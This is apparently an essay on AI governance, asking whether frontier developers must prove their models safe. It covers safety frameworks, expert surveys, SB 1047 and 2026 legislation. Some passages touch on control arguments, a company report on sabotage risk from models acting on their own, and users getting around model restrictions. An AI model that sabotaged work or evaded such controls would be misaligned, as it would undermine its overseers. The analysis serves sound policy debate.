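By the summer of 2026, inability arguments were failing for the strongest models, at least for hacking. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Like Anthropic with biological risk in 2025, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. By the start of September, it had decided that Astra did reach the critical level, but it still planned to release the model broadly soon. Only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

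Within a few weeks, OpenAI had moved from what Clymer and colleagues called an inability argument to a control argument. They had expected developers to make this change as models improved, so it isn't suspicious in itself. But the argument now depends much more on the restrictions, because the developer has to show that outsiders can't get around them. ChatGPT's first users disproved that kind of claim in a day.

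Anthropic was also relying on its safeguards. In August it published a 186-page risk report and said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the measures in the report. In February it had published a narrower "sabotage report" on the danger from models acting on their own (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). The August report covered "Model 2", an unreleased system that Anthropic had no plans to offer to the public but that its staff used heavily for coding and other work (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This is much more than companies published in 2023, and it lets outsiders challenge particular claims, but it is still a company's judgement of its own models.

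Many people had hoped that examining the models' internals would provide the missing evidence. Miotti and Wasil wanted companies to show that they understood how a model reaches its conclusions, and Evan Hubinger's plan for scaling policies depended on developers eventually being able to do so. In 2024 this was still far off. Clymer and colleagues wrote in *Safety Cases* that existing methods for examining a model's internals were too coarse to justify a claim that it was safe, and Buhl and colleagues added that even developers did not understand how their systems worked at that level.

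Some of the people who would have to make the case for safety doubt that they could. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. Another researcher said the field still had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune. He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them.

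Such beliefs aren't measurements, and people who speak out may be more worried than their colleagues, although Coxon said many executives and senior researchers expressed the same fears in private. Wasil wanted developers to supply the evidence because they know their models best, so the doubts of people with that knowledge deserve some weight.

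## How far did AI experts agree with the demand?

The scientists behind these calls presented them as a consensus. The Beijing and Venice statements both have the word in their titles, and Bengio and colleagues called their *Science* article a "short consensus paper". But they wrote in the same abstract that there was "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. The consensus was among the paper's 25 authors, who didn't claim that AI researchers in general shared it.

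### Counting the signatories

The website of IDAIS labels each signatory with the statements he or she signed, which makes it possible to count the overlap:

| Text | Names | Authors of the *Science* paper among them |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | 6 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 8 |
| *Science*, May 2024 | 25 | 25 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 8 |

The four lists contain 103 names but only 64 different people. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield are on all four. Hinton and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, are on three. Four signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation that supports the dialogues. However, 17 of the *Science* paper's authors were new supporters who had signed none of the IDAIS statements.

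The lists show that the demand had serious technical support, since Bengio, Hinton and Yao know as much about computing as anybody who disagreed with them. They also show that people with different employers and governments could accept the same wording. But a list of invited people can't show what share of a field agrees with them. If there were 10,000 AI researchers and only 5% supported the demand, that would still be 500 people, 20 times as many as on Beijing's list. The lists also don't show who declined.

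Signatories did not necessarily hold every view in the statements they signed. The Beijing signatories called for more than a third of AI research and development funds to go to safety. One of them was Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, who signed all three IDAIS statements. Later that month he publicly supported a figure of at least 10 or 15%, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Ya-Qin Zhang had also asked for less than a third. Signatories who differed this much from their own text on a number could easily also differ on how strictly to read a word like "onus".

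Supporters of the demand sometimes relied on statements that did not address who should bear the burden of proof. In their paper on affirmative safety, Wasil and colleagues cited a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. They agreed that the danger was serious, but a signatory could still believe that governments should do the testing and prove the danger.

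### How close were the Chinese signatories to their government?

About half of the Beijing signatories were from China. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the newsletter AI Safety in China described Xue Lan as highly influential in policy circles. Xue wanted countries to agree on "bottom lines" for the worst dangers, such as losing control of AI, much as they have global rules for civil aviation. According to the newsletter, this might mean Chinese diplomats would be open to the idea.

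That is a cautious inference, and the government's actions that month added little support for it. On 24 March, two weeks after the scientists had met senior officials, a vice minister of science and technology spoke about AI at a major forum but announced no new positions. The signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance were a surprise because they had not expressed major concerns about frontier AI before, but they did not commit their companies to anything.

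Chinese experts also disagreed about requiring approval in advance. Zhang Hongjiang wanted every future AI model to go through safety or security certification. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had drafted a national AI law that listed risky uses needing a regulator's prior approval. Another group of legal scholars published a rival draft on 16 March 2024, days after the Beijing dialogue, that left out the list and exempted free open-source models altogether. Under the rival draft, developers of "critical" systems would have to register them and produce evidence by testing them every year, but they wouldn't need permission to start. Neither draft came from the government.

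The Chinese signatures are therefore good evidence that a duty on developers to show safety was a respectable position among senior Chinese experts, but only weak evidence that China would adopt such a duty.

### What the surveys measured

In late April and early May 2023, just after Akash Wasil's blog post, a group at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 people and received 51 replies, 25 of them from staff of the AI companies. Respondents rated 50 practices. These six bear most directly on the burden of proof:

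| Companies should... | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Commission outside audits before deployment | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Publish their risk assessments and justify the remaining risks | 86.5% | 54.1% |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 84.3% | 56.9% |
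| Notify a government body before deployment | 72.5% | 25.5% |

Nearly all respondents wanted testing, but a company could follow the first three practices and still release a model after an inconclusive test. The figures of 92% and 98% are therefore not evidence of support for reversing the burden of proof. Only the practice on open-sourcing (publishing a model so that anyone can download and run it) reverses the burden. Seven of the 51 respondents rejected that practice, while none rejected risk assessments. It applies only to one kind of release, and it doesn't specify whom the company must convince.

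Support was weakest for involving the government, even though the company would only have to notify officials. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff rated this 0.5 on average and academics 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The low score from company staff is still notable because they were the most supportive group across the 50 practices overall.

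The survey was not independent of the people making the calls. Russell, Hadfield and two other IDAIS signatories, Robert Trager and Toby Ord, were among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, was also a named respondent. According to *Certified Safe*, he told the US Senate that "we need a licensing regime". Schuett and colleagues thanked Wasil and Joshua Clymer for suggestions. The researchers suspected that the abstract wording of the practices had raised agreement, because people can support an audit without agreeing on what the auditor may do.

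A later survey did cover safety cases. In August 2024, 76 experts rated 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Their specialities included AI safety, biological weapons, elections and discrimination. Between 62% and 87% thought outside audits before deployment would be effective, depending on the type of risk, and almost two-thirds put audits among their ten preferred measures. "Sharing safety cases" scored relatively low, and 7% of respondents considered it infeasible, the third-highest figure for any measure.

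This result may count against the *Science* proposal, but it is hard to know what the respondents were rating. The paper's list of measures describes "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" identically, as telling a regulator how the company makes its high-stakes decisions. If respondents saw that description, their answers have little to do with structured arguments for safety. Experts were also told to assume a competent regulator, which sets aside one of the main doubts about safety cases. Uuk and colleagues also warn that people who think a measure would work don't necessarily want it adopted.

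In a survey of 475 people that accompanied a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This question came closest to asking whether developers should have to show safety before development. But 82% wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be under public control if private companies developed it. Most of these researchers evidently accepted strong oversight but objected to stopping research while they waited for the evidence. Someone with those views could still support requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

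In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers for the largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and analysed 4,260 replies. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, a view about liability after harm has happened. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source. The survey contained no question about approval, so it does not show how many agreed with Schuett's respondents that a company should first show a powerful model to be safe.

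O'Donovan and colleagues asked what "one thing" worried people most, and only about 3% of answers concerned existential risk. They concluded that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that policymakers should deal with harms that are already a clear concern instead of speculating about future ones.

The 3% figure for existential risk understates how common the worry was. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Together the four come to about 11%, though some answers may be counted twice. That is roughly the same as the largest category, malicious use, which could include terrorists making a biological weapon, one of the dangers Bengio and colleagues had in mind. A person whose greatest worry is misinformation may also want companies to show that their models are safe. The replies date from 2024,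 before models could do much of what worried Bengio and colleagues in *Science*.

### The dissenters and the replies to them

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, but he thought the two were trying to regulate something that did not exist. In May 2024 he wrote on social media that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared urgent efforts to control superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by building and refining them over decades, and he expected AI to become safe in the same way.

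Bengio and colleagues agreed that the timing was uncertain, but replied that powerful general systems might arrive "within the current decade or the next" and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Their strict rules would take effect only when AI reached certain capabilities, so if LeCun was right about slow progress, they would cost companies little for years.

That is a better answer to LeCun's point about timing than to his point about engineering. The engineering point, like Karnofsky's case for imperfect safety policies, is weaker if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. LeCun's comparison with a cat is also much weaker now, because a model such as OpenAI's Astra can be dangerous at hacking even if it is far worse than a cat at other things.

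In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction from AI so that they could avoid competing with open-source models. He later argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that the manufacturer can't make a motor that is safe in all three. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument about phishing emails.

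On 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, with LeCun and Ng among its signatories. The signatories conceded that criminals could abuse openly available models, but noted that this was also true of proprietary ones. They believed that technology becomes safer when more people can examine it, and considered it naive to think that only tight control by a few companies could protect society. They feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power in those companies.

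Writing in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues tried to meet this concern in two ways. They wanted regulators to protect "low-risk use and low-risk academic research", avoid burdening small, predictable models, and give the closest scrutiny to the few systems "trained on billion-dollar supercomputers". They also proposed that outside auditors examine the internals of those systems, which would allow some independent scrutiny without publishing the model.

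Most university researchers would be unaffected by such a rule, so the replies answer much of the objection. They don't address the case of a company that wants to publish a frontier model, as Meta did with its largest Llama model in July 2024. Once anybody can download the model, its developer can't monitor users or withdraw access, so its safety case can't rely on either. The developer would have to show that the model was harmless even when people tried to misuse it. A closed competitor with an equally capable model could point to its safeguards and might be allowed to release it. The demand therefore favours closed models at the frontier. Bengio defended this kind of difference in a July 2024 essay. He accepted that open release had brought large benefits, but noted that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public.

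Inspection by appointed auditors is also narrower than what Mozilla's signatories wanted. A few auditors with full access may find problems that outsiders can't, but thousands of outsiders will try things the auditors didn't think of.

Other scholars wanted evidence of added danger before anyone restricted open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for comparing the risks of open models with those of existing technology, including closed models and web search. They found that research so far was insufficient to show how much open models added to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

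Bengio and colleagues, in their *Science* paper, also thought the evidence was poor, and wrote that with existing tests "issues can easily be missed". The two groups drew opposite conclusions because they started from different defaults. Kapoor and colleagues saw the lack of good evidence as a reason not to restrict open models yet, while Bengio and colleagues saw it as a reason for developers of the most powerful models to wait. As in Wasil's first argument, the right default depends on how bad the possible harms are. If the risk is a flood of spam, it makes sense to wait for evidence of harm before restricting a model, but if the risk is an engineered pandemic, it makes sense to demand evidence of safety before developers proceed.

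Critics who care most about existing harms, including O'Donovan and colleagues, complain instead that speculative dangers take attention away from real ones. Bengio and colleagues replied that "this is not a question of either/or", because both kinds of harm often have similar causes and solutions. Some measures, such as audits and incident reports, do address both. But attention and regulators' budgets are limited, and a team that spends a year reviewing a safety case about pandemics is not available to investigate discrimination in hiring.

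### Wider support in 2025, and a harder demand

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach a strongly enforced international agreement, by the end of 2026, on things AI must never do. Its signatories came from a much wider range of professions than those of the IDAIS statements. The campaign's website, AI Red Lines, lists Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher who had signed all three of the early IDAIS statements. The site's *Individual Signatories* includes a Swedish member of parliament, a former UN assistant secretary-general and the head of cyber security research at the bank Santander.

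The call was also worded more loosely. It left the choice of red lines to governments and did not specify who would have to prove that a system stayed within them. It avoided the word "extinction", which the organisers thought would lose more support than it gained. More people could sign a text like this, including some who would have refused to put the burden of proof on developers, so the longer list of signatories does not show that support for that demand grew.

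A month later, the Statement on Superintelligence went much further. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The statement, whose signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists expects the work to be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports going ahead (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

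Russell said the 2025 statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That resembles what he told the Senate in 2023, that a provider who can't meet the safety criteria can't sell the product. But the statement differs in important ways from the *Science* paper he co-wrote, which would let a developer go ahead once it had convinced a government that its plans kept the risk within limits. Under the 2025 statement, a developer with excellent evidence would still have to wait until most scientists accepted it and the public agreed. The statement also applies to development itself rather than to the developer's "plans".

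The signatories did not say how broad the consensus must be. If it meant nine scientists in ten, just over 10% of them could keep the ban in place. Judging by the AAAI respondents who opposed pausing research, there was no such consensus for imposing the ban either. Supporters of the ban can reply that the side bearing the burden of proof is supposed to lose when scientists are divided. Opponents can reply that this division is a reason not to put the burden on developers.

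Public support is easier to measure than expert support. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute also organised the statement, so it had an interest in the result. SiliconANGLE describes the 64% as people who wanted development either suspended until AI is proven safe or banned outright, which is a somewhat different group.

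In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked 1,690 adults about more ordinary rules. Of these, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system "found to pose a risk". Under that wording, somebody would first have to find the risk, so the burden of proof would still be on the government.

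## Did companies and governments accept the burden?

Polls and open letters bind nobody, so company promises and legislation are better evidence of whether companies and governments accepted the burden. Two questions help compare these texts: whether a developer must show somebody else that its system is safe before going ahead, and whether it must stop if it can't.

### The promise at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the call for safety cases, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. The first group included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines in March. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it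 couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul text therefore gives a firm answer to the second question. It also lacks the exception for reckless competitors that ARC Evals had offered in 2023. But the answer to the first question is no, because each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own risks and judges the result. In the earlier invented example, a model still had a 4.8% chance of being dangerous after a clean test. A company with a 5% threshold could release that model and keep its promise.

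Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four large developers had agreed at the British summit in 2023 to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report repeated in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

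The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks. These thresholds would have stopped companies from choosing their own limits. But later international meetings turned to national sovereignty, investment and AI adoption, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, an American think tank.

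### Safety cases that companies judge themselves

Google DeepMind came closest to adopting the scientists' method. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before general release. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. The developer must argue for safety, and doubt counts against release, but the reviewers work for the same company.

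OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 works similarly. Models with "high" capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those with "critical" capability also need them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor.

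Anthropic at first went further than either, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its own rules then no longer required it to stop while others continued, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge that each company would stop regardless of what the others did. Anthropic now publishes much more about its models' risks, but having to explain a risk does not prevent it from taking that risk.

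Outsiders gained a better view of that decision in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR would have access much like that of Anthropic employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those groups also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

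These evaluators can embarrass a company, and they are much better placed than earlier outside testers to notice a weak argument. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. METR's staff have only their access and their right to publish, and Anthropic still decides what to do if they tell it they are unconvinced.

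### The strictest draft of SB 1047

California came closest to putting such a duty into law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had asked Congress in autumn 2023 for a licensing body that would make developers demonstrate safety.

The bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or with similar abilities, which was beyond any model then in existence. It concerned four "hazardous capabilities":

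- helping to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- helping to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- causing damage on that scale by acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- posing other threats of comparable severity.

A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. Capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further could also count.

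In the April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the procedure went like this:

1. Before training, the developer decides whether it can make a "positive safety determination". That means it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has a hazardous capability or comes close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications.
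2. If it can, it certifies this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.
3. If it can't, it may still train the model, but it first needs strong security, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol that specifies which test results would be good enough.
4. After training, it tests the model and tries again to make the determination.
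5. If it still can't, it may release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless there remains an "unreasonable risk" that somebody could use it to cause one of the listed harms.

The first step looks much like what the scientists demanded. The developer had to rule out the danger and leave a safety margin, so a lack of evidence of danger would not have been enough. A model with a 4.8% chance of being dangerous would surely have failed.

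But the developer did not have to convince anyone, because the Frontier Model Division would receive the certificate and could advise the state's attorney general about violations, but did not approve models. If the certificate was based on tests after training, the developer could submit it up to 30 days after release. Perjury law would not have covered an honest but overconfident company, since perjury requires stating something one knows or believes to be false.

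Failing to make the determination did not stop a developer either; it only triggered the precautions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training. The bill could stop a developer through its ban on training or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer would judge that risk first. If the attorney general disagreed, the state would have to go to court, which could order a model shut down only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Even in its strictest form, the bill therefore gave developers a heavy burden of production but left most of the burden of persuasion with the state.

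The one easier way for a developer to make the determination was to rely on its model being no more capable than another that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked the dangerous abilities. That would have spared companies from repeating the same work for every similar model, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of measuring added risk. It also meant that one mistaken determination could clear a whole series of models.

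### From excluding danger to taking care

The test changed several times before the legislature passed the bill in August:

| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Early April | Decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, and take precautions if not |
| Later in April | Nothing extra, but it could use the same test to earn an exemption from the precautions |
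| A later draft | Give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, again for an exemption |
| Assembly committee's amendments | Take the precautions in every case |
| As passed | Take "reasonable care" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

The second version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), made it optional for developers to consider whether they could make a positive safety determination, which it renamed a "limited duty exemption". This changed little, because the determination had always worked as an exemption. Under both versions, a developer that couldn't make it faced the precautions.

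Next, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". Excluding a possibility means dealing with every way it might come about, or at least every reasonable one, while assurance comes in degrees. Neither phrase had a number attached, so it is unclear how much easier the new test was. A court would have had to decide whether a 1% chance of danger was compatible with reasonable assurance.

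The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* then proposed removing the exemption and requiring outside audits. This was stricter in that no company could avoid the precautions by certifying that its model was harmless. But it also removed the only provision under which a developer had to decide whether its model was dangerous.

The final standard, reasonable care, is the ordinary one in American negligence law. It mainly concerns how the developer behaves, not how dangerous the model is, so a developer may not be negligent for missing a danger that nobody in the industry knows how to detect. The final bill did keep one rule about the danger itself, a ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To enforce either rule, however, the state would have had to show that the company had broken it.

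Opponents of California's AI safety bill often described it as stricter than it was. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), critics were wrong about how confident developers would need to be in their models' safety, what perjury meant, and the scope of the "kill switch".

### Who wanted the bill, and who didn't

Hinton told the Senate committee that the bill took "a very sensible approach". Bengio praised it as "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", which implies that he wanted more. In August they joined Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. All three scientists had signed the *Science* paper that spring, so they were supporting a bill much weaker than the measures they had proposed.

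The Senate committee's analysis shows that lawmakers read some of the scientists' warnings. It quotes the 2023 pause letter at length, including the condition that labs should be confident of a system's effects before developing it, and also quotes the one-sentence statement on extinction. The phrase "burden of proof" also appears in the analysis, but it comes from the policy principles of TechEquity, an advocacy group concerned with employment, housing and healthcare. This is decent evidence that the warnings helped the bill, but it doesn't show that the wording of the bill's safety test came from them.

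A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the March draft, which had much the same procedure as the April one, put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" because they could not show that a model was safe without training it, and could not train it until they had shown that it was safe. The committee correctly replied that developers only had to assess whether they could determine that a model was safe, and could train it with precautions if they couldn't. The objection would have been fair if the bill had required proof of safety before training.

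The coalition had a stronger case when it objected to the bill's vagueness. The bill required developers to follow "industry best practices", which the industry was still working out. The committee partly agreed, remarking that the bill used the word "reasonable" in so many definitions that people might struggle to interpret it.

Even the Future of Life Institute, a supporter, thought the $500 million damage figure would be extremely hard to assess in early testing. Testers can see whether a model can break into a simulated power station, but they can't easily tell whether a real attack would cause $500 million or $400 million in damage, because that depends on how long the power stays off and who needs it.

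Another opponent, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, thought the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction". It also complained that developers would have to guard against what other people did with their models. That worry was greatest for developers of open models.

Not all the companies that had promised restraint at Seoul supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it and preferred federal rules. In July, Anthropic asked the state not to enforce the rules before harm occurred, and to concentrate instead on holding companies responsible after a catastrophe. This request matters because a duty to show safety does little unless somebody can enforce it before the harm. After the legislature adopted several of its suggestions, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

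Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence of how AI systems behave, and so treated the lack of it as a reason to delay legislation. Supporters of a burden of proof think developers should wait instead, because the evidence is poor.

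### Three states settle for disclosure

The laws that American states did pass require less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another American think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. A company can be fined for breaking its published rules, but it writes those rules itself, and SB 53 doesn't stop it from proceeding when its tests leave the danger unclear.

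New York's legislature originally went further. As first passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and rewrite the act along the lines of SB 53. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

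The loss of the ban mattered because New York gave up a rule based on danger itself, which a company could break even while fully following its own framework. The original would not have met the first test either, though, because developers would have judged the risk themselves before release and the state would have had to prove them wrong.

Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require such audits. An auditor may find that a company has neglected its own safety rules, which a published document alone would not reveal. But the audits aren't tied to releases, so a company could train a model, release it and replace it with a better one between two audits.

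California may soon adopt stronger measures. On 7 December 2026, state legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would place a burden of proof on developers only if a developer could end it by showing that its system was safe; otherwise, it would stop them whatever evidence they had.

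In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they define in advance which risks they will accept, go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The AI Office can ask for more information and can ultimately restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models beforehand. So a developer has to justify itself to a regulator, but in a doubtful case it can usually start selling the model before the doubt is resolved. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so the scientists influenced it directly.

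### Washington, from overriding the states to blocking models

The federal government resisted such rules for much of the period before 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials dismissed national security worries about AI for months and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

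The government soon found that it had no suitable way to stop a model. The Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who was proposing compulsory shutdown switches. The government acted after concluding that the models were dangerous, and Anthropic had not needed to persuade anyone beforehand that they were safe.

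On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work about a month before the standards for their checks are settled. Because the Accord is voluntary, it sets no legal consequence for a company that fails to convince its auditor.

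In practice, companies may already need the government's agreement to release a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Such an informal system can block a release, but companies have no published standard to meet and outsiders can't tell why officials approved a release.

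Congress had meanwhile moved a long way in six months, as Representative Lori Trahan's proposals show. In June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July it had become the FRONTIER Act. Under this version, a new Commerce Department official would license private organisations to verify companies' safety work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it left the release of seriously threatening models "in the hands of the developers" and overrode state laws with no end date. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models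 and leave stronger state laws in force.

Senators were considering a similar power in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to combine it with an override of state laws and a duty of care for AI companies, the standard SB 1047 had ended up with. Two days later, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI asked senators to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The coalition didn't ask for the licensing body that the institute and Encode had proposed in 2023, but the two groups may still want one, since the coalition presented its requests as a minimum.

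### Three bills in December

By early December there were three serious proposals, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. They differ on who would have to prove what:

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What would stop it | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | Developer waits |
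| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Depends on the standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | A government decision to block it | Developer can probably go ahead |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to the 2023 and 2024 demand. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. If a developer needs approval to release a model, an official who remains unsure can withhold that approval. The burden would depend on what a developer must show to get approval. If the regulator had to approve any model that passed a fixed list of tests, the regime would resemble Sam Altman's 2023 proposal, under which a model with an unforeseen danger could pass.

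Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would have officials test models before release and before companies used them internally, a stage that most earlier laws missed. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. These powers are strong, but several of them leave the government to look for danger.

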